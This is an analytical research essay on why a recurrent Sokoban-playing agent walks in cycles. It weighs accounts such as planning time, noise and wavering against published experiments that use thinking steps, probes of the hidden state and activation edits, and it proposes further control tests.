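The Sokoban agent can't discover anything new about the board by walking in a circle, because every picture shows the whole position. It doesn't need to test the rules either, because they never change. In many other games, an agent has to move to discover things, just as a robot in a building may have to look around a corner.

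An agent that sees the whole board could still use it as a memory. The player's position appears in every picture, so an agent could stand beside a box as a reminder to push it next. This would be particularly useful to an agent with no hidden state. Hanna and Corrado cite earlier work in which researchers gave agents actions for writing to a memory and showed them its contents with the next observation. The player's position could serve as a crude version of such a memory.

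The DRC seems to have little need to use the player's position as memory. The player can stand on at most 64 squares, while the hidden state contains thousands of numbers. After a complete circle, the player is also back where it began, so anything the agent keeps from the circle must be in its hidden state.

Moving could still help the way rotating a Tetris piece does. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the part of the network that processes the picture starts new route segments at the player, the boxes and the targets. When the player moves, some of those segments start from a different square, which might help the network find a route sooner.

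If the agent needs the movement itself, thinking steps with a fixed picture should be a poor substitute for walking. In the level described at the beginning, six such steps replaced the walk completely and led to the same solution, so the agent did not need to move, at least in that level.

### An unsettled start

Recurrent networks normally begin each game with a hidden state of zeros, which is very different from the state a few moves later. The agent's first moves might be erratic simply because its activations have not yet reached their usual range, and it would look more purposeful once they had.

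This explanation fits the early timing of most cycles. But every training game began with the blank state, so if a few sensible opening moves had been easy to learn, training should have produced them. Cycles that begin in the middle of a game are also hard to explain this way.

The main difficulty is defining "settling". When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes, they left out the first five steps of each game. They explain in the main text that the plan is "still forming" during those steps, and in an appendix they mention "potential noise" while the network works out its strategy. Both descriptions may be right. The network extends routes through the hidden state one square at a time, so a long route takes several updates to appear. A probe applied too early would detect only an incomplete plan, and its readings would seem noisy.

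A pure start-up artefact should disappear after about the same time on every level, because it depends only on the blank state. A plan should take longer to form when the routes are long or when the first ones fail.

Another way to separate the two explanations would be to start a game with a hidden state copied from the middle of a different level. The activations would be in their normal range, but the plan would be wrong for the new board. The start-up account predicts few idle moves, or at least fewer than usual. The computation account predicts that the agent will still need time, perhaps more than usual because it must first discard the old plan.

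### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts under five conditions. In the first, the experimenters give the agent thinking steps before its first move. In the second, they retrain it so that waiting reduces its return less. This would require weakening the discount as well as the penalty, since the discount causes most of the reduction. The third condition uses a harder set of levels.

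In the fourth, the experimenters erase the hidden state in the middle of a cycle. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar during ordinary play, erasing what particular channels had carried over from earlier and letting the network recompute those channels. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels, to make the numbers equal, still reduced it by 41.3%. The agent depends on a remembered plan, so if it idles to build one, losing it partway through should make the agent start again.

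In the last condition, the experimenters read the plan from the hidden state at each step of a cycle. This is probably the most informative of the five conditions. Thinking steps alone can't distinguish the computation account from wavering or an unsettled start, because all three explanations predict fewer cycles.

| Account | Thinking time first | Cheaper waiting | Harder levels | Memory wiped during the cycle | Plan read during the cycle |
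|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Fewer cycles | More cycles | More cycles where extra time can help | Idling starts again | The plan improves, then the agent acts on it |
| Noise | Little change | More cycles, because mistakes cost less | More cycles only if moves look more alike | The cycle still ends by chance | The plan stays the same while the move departs from it |
| Wavering | Fewer cycles, if the choice settles | Little change | Depends on how many options are nearly equal | The choice starts afresh | The plan switches between routes of similar quality |
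| Indifference | No change once a level is locked | No change once a level is locked | More cycles, because the agent locks more levels | Circling continues | No plan leads to further reward |
| Putting off a loss | Cycles remain, because the loss still lies ahead | More cycles | More cycles if losses are more common | Stalling continues | The plan is finished, and its next move is costly |
| Position as memory | Cycles remain, because the player has not moved | More cycles | More cycles if there is more to remember | The agent recovers part of its plan from where it stands | The plan changes with the player's position |
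| Unsettled start | Fewer cycles | Little change | Little change | Erratic moves return | Readings are poor at first and improve at the same rate on every level |
| Counting artefact | No consistent change | No consistent change | More cycles, because games last longer | No consistent change | No common pattern |

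## Tests that give the agent time or change the price of waiting

DeepMind and FAR.AI have both given a trained agent thinking time before its first move. FAR.AI has also replaced individual cycles with thinking steps, and has trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting. In each experiment, the researchers changed what the network received or which actions it had, then recorded how it played.

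### Thinking steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested forced NOOPs on five separately trained DRC networks, using the same 5,000 medium levels for each. They concluded from the gain of about 5 percentage points that the networks had learned a "scalable strategy", which builds and refines a solution through a series of identical steps.

The LSTM did not improve, which is evidence against the simplest start-up explanation, that any recurrent network plays better once its hidden state has had time to move away from zero. But the LSTM was also much weaker than DRC(3,3). An LSTM with three layers and three ticks solved 74% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3), and the LSTM in the thinking-step test had only one layer and one tick. Extra time is unlikely to help a network with positions it never learned to handle.

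Two single-layer networks make a better comparison. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) benefits from thinking steps, much as DRC(3,3) does. Bush and colleagues found that thinking steps helped DRC(1,9), which runs its one layer nine times per step, solve only 0.8% more medium levels. The two designs have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in how many times the layer runs per step, so a network that already runs its layer many times seems to benefit less from thinking steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because different teams trained the two networks.

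Bush and colleagues also measured this benefit during the early training of their own DRC(3,3). They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved after five thinking steps than without them. The gain was largest in the copies from which a probe could best read the future moves of the player and the boxes. We would expect this if the network uses the time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation doesn't show that one depends on the other.

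In the FAR.AI replication, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the DRC on all 50,000 medium validation levels, repeating the opening picture up to 16 times. The success rate peaked at 81.3% with six thinking steps, or 18 ticks, then stayed level or dropped slightly with more. A search program that examines more positions the longer it runs would normally keep improving, so the DRC's strategy scales only over a short range. Perhaps the hidden state has settled by then and further updates change little, or perhaps the remaining failures have causes that more time can't fix.

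They also tried 2 to 128 thinking steps on more than 1,100 levels from a Sokoban website, many of them larger than the training levels. On most collections, two to four steps helped a little and longer waits added almost nothing. Results on individual levels were erratic. The network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved another only with at least 32, and a third only with 128. Since the network had eight chances at each level, it may have solved some of these because of small, accidental differences in the hidden state, not because it needed that much time.

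### What the extra time changes

The overall gain conceals changes in both directions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the agent's games with six thinking steps to its games on the same levels without them:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
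| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With the thinking steps, the agent solved about 29% of the levels that it otherwise failed. It newly solved about three levels for each one it newly failed, and its return rose on between three and four levels for each one where it fell. Any disturbance to the hidden state would help on some levels and hurt on others, but if the thinking steps did only that, the gains and losses should roughly balance. The claim that thinking steps benefit the agent therefore holds on average for this network, though only about a quarter of the levels improved.

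Some of the higher returns probably come from games in which thinking steps merely replaced circling. Circling lowers the return and the thinking steps did not, so the swap would raise the return even if the agent then played exactly the same solution.

In one published case study, extra time let the agent solve a level it otherwise failed. The level has boxes A to D, each with its own target in the best solution. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushed C one square to the right, then went back for A. By then, it could no longer get B to its target. It put C and D on theirs and stayed mostly still for the rest of the game. After six thinking steps, it pushed A first and solved the level.

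The agent's idleness at the end of the failed game is probably indifference, since it had little or nothing left to gain. The early mistake is more interesting because extra time would have prevented it, yet the researchers describe no pacing before it. If the agent idles when it needs to think, it evidently doesn't do so every time.

In another case study by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, thinking made the solution longer. Without thinking steps, the agent pushed C partway, put A and B on their targets, and then finished with C and D on its way back. After six thinking steps, it still solved the level, but it began with B and had to walk back to A before finishing with C and D.

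To test whether haste explains the failures more generally, the team recorded when each box reached a target. Across all levels, thinking steps made the agent place every box sooner. On the levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, thinking made it place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the agent as more "patient" after thinking. They suggest that without the extra time, it sometimes pushes a few boxes onto the nearest targets and makes the level unsolvable.

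The delay of the first box is the clearest part of this evidence. The averages leave out boxes that never reach a target, so the averages for failed games mostly cover boxes that were easy to place, which makes the agent look faster in those games. This bias matters less for the first box, which the agent can usually place even in a failed game. The result for the fourth box is harder to interpret because a failed game never has all four boxes on targets at once, so the agent could have placed a fourth box only after taking another one off.

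### Do harder levels need more thinking steps?

If the agent needs time to work out a solution, it should need more time on harder levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the medium levels by the fewest thinking steps with which the network solved them. They then measured difficulty with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the partial solution that looks most promising. They used two measures, the length of the shortest solution and the number of positions A* examined before finding it.

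Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions on average. The number of positions that A* examined was only weakly related to the thinking steps required, and the results were noisy. The researchers suggest that the network and A* use different heuristics, which would affect how much each has to search but not the length of the best solution. This is plausible because A* may spend most of its time on dead ends that the network never explores, while Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network extends its routes only a few squares per tick.

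The link with solution length could also come from the way the team grouped the levels. Suppose extra time doesn't help, and each number of thinking steps just gives the network another chance with a slightly different hidden state. It would solve most easy levels at the first attempt, and some hard ones only after several. Hard levels, which tend to have longer solutions, would then seem to need more thinking steps.

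The smaller network, DRC(1,1), provides some evidence against this. Repeated chances should have produced the same pattern in it, but the levels it solved with more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that DRC(1,1) has a limited capacity to plan. A more direct check would be to give DRC(3,3) several attempts at each level with the same number of thinking steps but a little random noise in its hidden state. This would show how much of the trend is due to chance.

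### Replacing circles with thinking steps

Thinking steps also reduce pacing. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps of play disappeared. The count does not show whether the agent postponed some of those cycles until after the fifth step.

In DRC(1,1), about 60% of the early cycles disappeared, which is why the team thinks more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental. But a thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only one tick, compared with three for DRC(3,3), so if the cycles provide time to compute, the same number of thinking steps should replace fewer of them in DRC(1,1). Giving the smaller network three times as many steps would make the comparison fairer.

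The FAR.AI team also tested the 13,702 recorded cycles one by one. They took the agent back to where a cycle of N steps began, gave it N thinking steps instead, and let it play on. They then asked two separate questions:

- *Does the agent start circling again?* In 86.74% of cases, no cycle began on the very next step. In 82.39%, none began within the next N steps.
- *Does it then play as it did before?* In at least 60% of levels, the game passed through exactly the same positions as the original for at least 30 steps after the cycle.

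An agent could stop circling and then play a different solution, so a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues blurred the measures by writing that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared". The experimenters replaced the original cycle in every case, and 82.39% is the proportion of cases in which no new cycle followed within N steps. The 75% from the other experiment is the share of cycles that thinking steps removed, and it applies only to early cycles.

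The 82.39% is less impressive when compared with the result for real cycles. Another cycle starts within the next N steps after only 1.2% of real cycles, compared with 17.6% of the time when thinking steps replace the cycle. Some of the gap arises because overlapping cycles are merged, but 17.6% is also high compared with ordinary play. If the agent played all 50,000 levels and its games averaged about 55 steps, a cycle began about once every 200 steps, so one would begin in about 2% of randomly chosen four-step stretches.

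So in about one case in six, standing still was not a full substitute for walking. The agent may have needed more time, or it may have been circling because of a problem that more time couldn't fix, such as a locked level. Separating the games the agent won from those it lost would help distinguish these explanations. If most of the repeated circling came from lost games, the thinking steps would be a better substitute for walking than the overall figure indicates.

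When the agent received a fixed picture instead of a changing one, it still made the same moves afterwards. This is good evidence that the walk itself is usually unnecessary. It also counts against the idea that the agent uses its position as a reminder or needs to see the board with the player in different places.

The match does not show that the time was useful, because replacing a circle that contributed nothing to the plan with thinking steps might also leave the later moves unchanged. Experimenters can't delete the circle and compare the results, because an agent with the same board and hidden state would normally start the same circle again. A better comparison would vary the number of thinking steps. If the agent circles for six steps because it needs six steps of computation, replacing the circle with a single thinking step should often leave it circling. If one thinking step works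 as well as six, a small change in the hidden state was probably enough to stop the circling.

The detailed results on cycles come from only one of the five DRC(3,3) networks the team trained. Counting cycles in the other four would show whether this many is typical.

### A cheaper way to wait

The original agent has no NOOP, so Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents with NOOP as a fifth action and a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points for using it. They trained them for 800 million steps, with three random seeds (separate starting points for training).

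The agents used NOOPs instead of moving in cycles, and the total number of idle steps stayed roughly constant. Even when a NOOP carries the same penalty as a move, it has an advantage over a cycle because it can waste a single step, whereas the shortest cycle takes two, one away and one back.

This substitution is hard to explain as noise. If the agent circled because it sometimes sampled a bad move by mistake, then after NOOP was added as a fifth action, the cycles should continue at about the same rate and accidental NOOPs should add to the total amount of idling. A steady total makes more sense if the agent has some number of steps to pass and uses whichever idle action suits it best.

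Lowering the penalty did not lead to more waiting, but this may still be consistent with the computation account. Most of what the agent loses by waiting comes from the discount, which the experiment did not change. In the earlier example of a level with a 70% chance of success, halving the penalty lowers the threshold for a four-step wait only from about 84% to about 80%. A change this small might have little effect on how often the agent waits, and three seeds might not be enough to detect that effect.

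The experiment still doesn't show why the agent waits. An agent wavering between two routes could use NOOPs to stand still until it committed to one, instead of setting off and turning back. An agent with an unsettled hidden state could learn to do nothing until its activations reached their usual range. In both cases, NOOPs would replace cycles, as they did in the experiment.

An indifferent agent should also replace moves with NOOPs on locked levels. If the penalty is 0.05 points for a NOOP and 0.1 for a move, an agent with nothing left to gain should stand still for the rest of the game. Many of the NOOPs could therefore come from lost games, even if the agent rarely waited in the games it won.

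The agents' success rates ranged from 60% to 70%. This difference is about twice the gain from six thinking steps, though Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the performance similar. It also makes idle steps harder to compare, because an agent that fails more levels spends more time in lost games. Counting only the idle steps before the first push would avoid most of this problem.

Experimenters could also use these agents to test whether waiting helps. They could leave a trained agent unchanged but block its NOOPs before the first push, making it take its next-ranked move instead. The agent should then lock more levels if it had been using the time to find a better solution. If it waits out of habit, it should solve about as many levels as before, but sooner. The agent might walk in circles instead of using NOOPs, so the experimenters would have to block that too.

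### Controls that are still missing

The published experiments change how much time the agent has. The most useful missing tests would change whether it keeps the updates made to its hidden state during that time. One possible test would let the agent walk in a circle but leave it with exactly the same board and hidden state as before. The experimenters could freeze the hidden state while they move the player around the recorded circle, or let the hidden state update normally and then reset it to a copy saved before the circle.

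Neither method is informative by itself, because an agent that always takes its top-ranked move would repeat the circle whatever had caused it, and would keep repeating it if the experimenters kept undoing the change. The experimenters would also have to stop the agent from circling again, for instance by making it take its second-ranked move whenever the top-ranked one would start the same circle. They could then compare its success rate with that of an agent that had made the same circle and kept the updated hidden state. If the circle improved the plan, the agent with the old hidden state should make more mistakes.

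The choice of hidden state for the reset matters. The network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* carries two sets of activations between steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one set, the cell state, with its average values at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the other set, the network could not solve any level. Resetting to average values could therefore ruin the agent's play even if the circle had been useless. Restoring a copy of both sets saved just before the circle would avoid this, because the network itself had produced those activations on the same board.

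Freezing only some of the channels might be even more informative. If the agent circles to improve its plan, freezing the 59 route channels while it circles should remove most of the benefit, while freezing the other 37 should have less effect. If the two freezes had similar effects, the agent would seem to be using the time for something other than extending its routes.

The transplant described earlier, which starts a level with a hidden state from another level, would test whether the early cycles come from a blank hidden state. A simple version would give the network six thinking steps with the picture of a different level, then switch to the real one. If the blank state is the cause, this should remove roughly 75% of the early cycles, about as many as six thinking steps with the correct picture remove. If the agent needs time to work out the specific level, the wrong picture should remove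 far fewer.

The test would be cleaner with a hidden state from the last few steps of a solved game. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network erases moves from its plan as it carries them out, so few of the old routes should remain near the end of a game, though the activations should still be in their usual range. If the computation account is right, the agent should then pace about as much as it does after a blank start.

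Bush and colleagues did something similar by making walls appear and disappear during a game. In their examples, the network revised its plan to suit the new board. This suggests that an active hidden state can adapt to a sudden change, as it would have to after a transplant. But they focused on the plans rather than on how often the agent paced after the change.

The remaining control is to count cycles in an agent without memory. For the ResNet, the FAR.AI team has published no count, only an argument that such a network cannot pace and a remark that cycles almost never occur. The count should include a cycle only if the agent leaves it and then makes some progress, so that a single endless loop does not inflate the total.

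The ResNet also differs from the DRC in size and design. A closer match would be a DRC(3,3) trained with its hidden state reset at every step. It would have the same layers and ticks as the pacing agent but would gain nothing by waiting. Guez and colleagues used a DRC(1,1) reset in this way to select the medium levels, and it solved about 95% of the easy ones, so a DRC can learn to play well without memory. If the memoryless DRC(3,3) still circled and then solved levels about as often as the pacing agent, that would be strong evidence against the computation account.

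In the first test, after the agent circles, the experimenters restore its hidden state from before the circle and prevent it from circling again.

| Account | Old hidden state restored | Settled state from another level | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The agent plays worse | Early cycles remain, perhaps more than usual | Almost no cycles followed by progress |
| Noise | No difference | No difference | As many cycles, if its move probabilities are equally spread |
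| Wavering | Similar success, in fewer steps | Early cycles remain where routes are evenly matched | It commits at once or loops without end |
| Indifference | No difference | No difference | It still wanders on locked levels |
| Putting off a loss | The costly move comes sooner | No difference | It stalls until chance or the time limit intervenes |
| Position as memory | Little difference, because the player stands in the same place | Little difference | More idle moves, because it has no other memory |
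| Unsettled start | Worse play only after circles at the start | Few early cycles | No start-up cycles, because it has no hidden state to settle |

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a freeze, reset or transplant test on the agent's cycles, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. In the closest experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues erased channels during ordinary play, not during cycles. Other researchers could run most of these controls on the networks FAR.AI has released. Only the memoryless DRC(3,3) would need new training.

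## Whether the plan improves while the agent paces

Behavioural tests show what the agent does after walking in a circle, but not whether its plan improved during the walk. To find out, researchers have to read the plan from its hidden state at each step.

### Reading a plan from the hidden state

This is easier in the DRC than in most networks, because its hidden state has the same layout as the board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that takes the 192 activations for one square and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, or "none" if it never will. The probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations, using fixed weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Applying it to every square gives a map of arrows, which tend to form routes from boxes to targets.

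The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "none" would be right about nine times out of ten. The F1 score avoids this problem. For a given direction, *precision* is the share of the predicted arrows that prove correct, and *recall* is the share of the actual pushes that the probe predicted. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The box-direction probe scored 86.4% on hard levels, whereas a probe that never predicted an arrow would score zero for every direction. It also correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

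The map is almost a full plan, but, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and its walks between them. Each square also has room for only one arrow, so the map can't show a box crossing the same square twice in different directions.

### Testing whether the network uses the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To check, the team edited the activations so that the probe predicted a different push, then watched where the box went. Let h be the activations at the box's square and p the probe's weights for the new direction, so that h·p is that direction's total. The smallest change that raises the total to a chosen level α is:

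h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The edit also set the totals for the other answers to zero. With α at 30, it changed the agent's move as intended in 49.3% of about 24,000 cases.

Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would obviously have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. A best-case calculation therefore covered all three alternative directions for each push and counted a success if at least one worked without such a mistake. This raised the figure to 82.5%.

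However, the best case gives each edit three chances. Three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the higher figure is weak evidence about why the other edits failed. The average is convincing evidence that the network uses these activations, since a network that ignored them would hardly ever have moved the box in the chosen direction.

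A similar probe for the player's own route shows why the editing test matters. It scored 72.3% on prediction, but editing what it read changed the agent's move in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% at best. The plan seems to consist mainly of the box routes, and the network probably works out much of the player's route from them.

### The same kind of plan in a second network

At about the same time, Bush and colleagues found plans of this kind in a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. The two studies were not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI worked on both, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the spatial layout of their probes and some of the labels from Bush and colleagues. Bush and colleagues used two maps, one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square and one for the direction from which the player will next enter it. Their smallest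 probes took 32 activations as input and had 160 weights in all. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

In the middle layer, the box probe's F1 score was between 91% and 93% for each of the four directions. A probe of the same size, given only the contents of the square, scored zero for three directions and 31% for the fourth, so the box probe could not have computed the routes by itself. Bush and colleagues tested on the easier, unfiltered levels, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 86.4% from FAR.AI's network.

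They then edited whole routes. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. During play, they added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent followed the long route and solved the level.

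| Edited layer | Player's path | Box's route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random edits of a similar size succeeded in between 4% and 34% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of level.

The player's path was easy to change here, but the corresponding edits hardly affected FAR.AI's network. This may be because Bush and colleagues blocked the short path at every step, and the edits worked much less well when they left it open. Their levels were also simple, and either path led to a solution. Both studies support the claim that the network follows a plan for the boxes, but the role of the player's path is less clear.

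Bush and colleagues also read the maps during five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 games. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. In their conference slides, they say this is why thinking time helps the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their own networks. But the experimenters imposed the thinking time in both studies, so the results don't show what happens when the agent paces by itself.

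### Comparing cycles with ordinary play

To test whether the plan improves while the agent paces, Taufeeque and colleagues applied their box-direction probe during cycles. They reasoned that if the agent uses cycles to improve its plan, the plan should be worse than usual when a cycle starts and should change faster during the cycle. Because a plan's length and accuracy also depend on how far the game has progressed, they paired each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle, taken from the same point in a randomly chosen game.

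On hard levels, they found:

| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Gain in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Plan growth here means the increase in the number of squares with an arrow. On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 outside them.

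The team writes that plans change 60% faster during cycles on hard levels (0.96 versus 0.60). They note that the two distributions overlap, and they interpret the cycles with little improvement as accidental.

The 60% figure is calculated correctly, but it compares plans with different starting scores. A plan that scores 51% has more mistakes left to correct than one that scores 68%. If every step corrected the same proportion of the remaining mistakes, the worse plan would gain more points per step even if the network worked the same way in both cases.

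We can check this roughly by dividing each gain by the distance to a perfect score:

- In cycles: 0.96 / (100 − 51.13) = 1.96% of the gap per step
- Outside cycles: 0.60 / (100 − 68.13) = 1.88% of the gap per step

Measured like this, the two rates are almost equal, and the 60% difference shrinks to about 4%.

This calculation divides one average by another, which need not equal the average of the ratios for individual games. It also assumes that improvement is proportional to the remaining gap, which nobody has tested. Each gain has a margin of error of 0.15 points, so the true rate outside cycles could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.4%.

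A perfect score may also be the wrong ceiling, because the probe itself makes mistakes and averages only 86.4% even after the opening steps. If the ceiling is 86.4%, the plan closes 2.7% of the gap per step in cycles and 3.3% per step outside them. The data therefore don't establish that plans improve faster in cycles once we allow for where they started.

Two other differences between the groups could affect the result. While the agent paces without touching a box, the list of pushes still to come stays the same. In ordinary play, the agent carries out some of those pushes, so they drop off the list. The remaining pushes are further in the future, which may make them harder to predict and so lower the score.

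Each push the agent makes also shortens the plan, usually by one square, which reduces the plan's measured growth outside cycles. Pushes would explain the whole difference of 0.66 squares per step only if the agent pushed a box on about two out of three ordinary steps. That seems too often for the start of a game, when the agent is usually still walking to its first box, but pushes could explain part of the difference.

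The levels may also differ. A hard level could cause both a poor plan and a cycle without the poor plan causing the cycle. The agent also fails more than half the time on the hard set, so some of the cycles probably come from games it has already lost. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the steps by time but do not report matching them by difficulty or by whether the agent went on to win.

A better comparison would also match the plans by starting quality. For each cycle, the experimenters could find an ordinary stretch of play at the same point in the game, on a similarly hard level, with the same starting F1 score. Or they could copy the game when a cycle begins, so that both copies start with the same plan, then let the agent keep circling in one copy and make it walk towards a box in the other.

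### Why the account does not need faster improvement

If such a comparison found equal rates, it would count against the phrase "60% faster" but not against the computation account. The DRC runs three ticks per step whether the player is circling or walking to a box, so there is no obvious reason for it to plan faster while circling. The account requires only that a poor plan makes the agent more likely to wait and that an ordinary step of computation tends to improve the plan. Circling would then help by postponing the next push until the plan is better.

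The 17-point difference at the start is therefore more relevant. Cycles tend to begin when the plan is poor, as the account predicts, although level difficulty could explain some of this.

Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the network probably does not represent whether the agent is in a cycle. They trained another probe to detect cycles, and it scored only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The result applies mainly to later cycles, however, because the probe's training data left out the first five steps of each game.

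The small size of the improvement is a bigger problem for the account. At 0.96 points per step, a four-step circle would raise the plan's average score from about 51% to 55%, so the agent would resume play with a plan still well below the comparison group's 68%. Reaching 68% at that rate would take about 18 steps.

The cycles may still have been useful. Correcting one arrow can let the agent solve a level it would otherwise fail while hardly changing the score, and long cycles in lost games may pull the average down. But these averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent usually waits until its plan is complete. Testing that idea would require the score at the end of each cycle, separately for games that the agent won.

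### A network whose plan does not improve with time

The F1 score might also rise during a game for reasons unrelated to memory, such as having fewer pushes left to predict. The ResNet has no memory, so it can serve as a check for such effects.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet too, and it scored 84.5%. The ResNet therefore has a similar plan, and the probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, but the plan did not improve as the game went on.

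In a ResNet, the plan improves within a single step, from one layer to the next. Bush and colleagues saw this in their own 24-block ResNet. Their box probe became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and their probe for the player's path up to about the sixteenth. A recurrent network can continue this kind of refinement over several steps.

The contrast makes it unlikely that the DRC's score rises only because of how the researchers calculate it. But a network with a memory can gradually converge on one course of action, which would raise the score even if that course were no better than the alternatives.

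### A better plan or a firmer choice

The probe's answers count as correct if they match what the agent does later. Bush and colleagues state clearly that these labels depend on the agent's own behaviour, and that one can assign them only after watching the whole game. They still treat the F1 score as a measure of the plan's quality, but it more accurately measures how well the plan at one moment predicts the agent's later moves.

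Suppose the agent is wavering between two routes of equal length. The map shows the left-hand route at first, but the agent eventually takes the right-hand one. The early map scores badly because it doesn't match the route the agent took, and the score rises once the agent settles on the right-hand route, even though the plan is no better. If the right-hand route made the level unsolvable, the score would rise while the plan got worse.

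The low scores at the start of cycles are ambiguous in the same way. An agent that switches plans will have a low score just beforehand, whatever caused the switch. The wavering and computation accounts therefore both predict a low score at the start of a cycle and a rise during it.

Measuring how much the plan grows partly avoids this problem, because counting arrows doesn't require knowing what the agent does next. But the added arrows may all be wrong, so growth is not a good measure of the plan's quality either.

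Some evidence suggests that the network improves its plans as well as settling on one. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to follow a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually found a better one. In a nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps, and on the fifth the agent switched from the imposed route to a shorter one. A network that only kept to its current plan would have continued on the imposed route. However, the edits changed only the current square, so traces of the original plan probably survived elsewhere, and the agent may just have returned to it.

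Stronger evidence comes from levels that Bush and colleagues built as traps. Each level has a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box next to that target. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, which contains another box and target. To solve the level, the agent must first push the nearer box out of the way.

The agent solved none of the 200 levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. On a related set with corridors of different lengths, it solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the map at first has the player stepping straight into the nearer box and blocking the corridor. After a few thinking steps, it changes to a route that works.

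In these levels, the later plan was better, because the agent won with it and lost with the earlier one. Bush and colleagues also produced the same effect without giving the agent extra time, by writing the right direction into its hidden state.

The traps also provide some evidence against the computation account. On these levels, the agent in this study never waited long enough to avoid the mistake, even though it could choose to stand still and each step lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Its hidden state may have represented its first plan as complete, giving it no reason to wait. If poor plans do trigger pacing, they probably do so only when something in the hidden state marks them as unfinished.

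### Scoring plans by whether they work

To tell whether the plan improves during the agent's own cycles or the agent only becomes firmer in its choice, researchers would have to score each plan without looking at what the agent does next. They could read the map of arrows at every step of a cycle and give it to an ordinary search program. The program could push boxes only along the arrows, but it would be free to choose the order of the boxes and the player's walks, which the map leaves out. The plan would count as good if the program could solve the level this way.

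If pacing improves the plan, more of the maps should contain a solution at the end of a cycle than at the beginning. If pacing only settles which plan the agent will follow, the maps should increasingly match its later moves, but the share containing a solution should stay about the same.

This test may be too strict on its own. Bush and colleagues found that the maps often have small flaws, such as one missing arrow in an otherwise complete route, and a single gap would make the program fail. A more forgiving version would check only whether the level could still be solved after the next push in the plan. That push is the most important decision at the end of a circle because, unlike a walk, it often can't be undone.

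Running a search program on every step of all 13,702 cycles could take a long time, but a few hundred cycles from the start of games would probably be enough to reveal a large effect. The researchers should also train a new probe that includes the first five steps.

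## What the extra steps compute, and what ends the wait

Even if a plan improves during a wait, this does not show how the network improved it, so we still need to answer the objection that the network may only be extracting more complex features, as a deeper network would.

Six thinking steps put the hidden state through 54 more layers of computation, so the comparison with a deeper network is fair. But a deeper network can also plan, since the ResNet's plan forms from one layer to the next. Whether the extra steps are planning depends on what the repeated layers compute, which researchers have partly worked out from the network's weights.

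### Routes stored square by square

For *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They labelled 59 of them *path channels* because their numbers match future moves. Twenty of these track the boxes, ten track the player, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, some mark objects such as targets, some hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

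In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that a box there will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one has happened. The probe's map could not show this because it has only one arrow per square.

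The team edited the box channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded in 86.3% of them. A position counted as a success if at least one alternative direction worked. The best-case figure for the box-direction probe was 82.5%.

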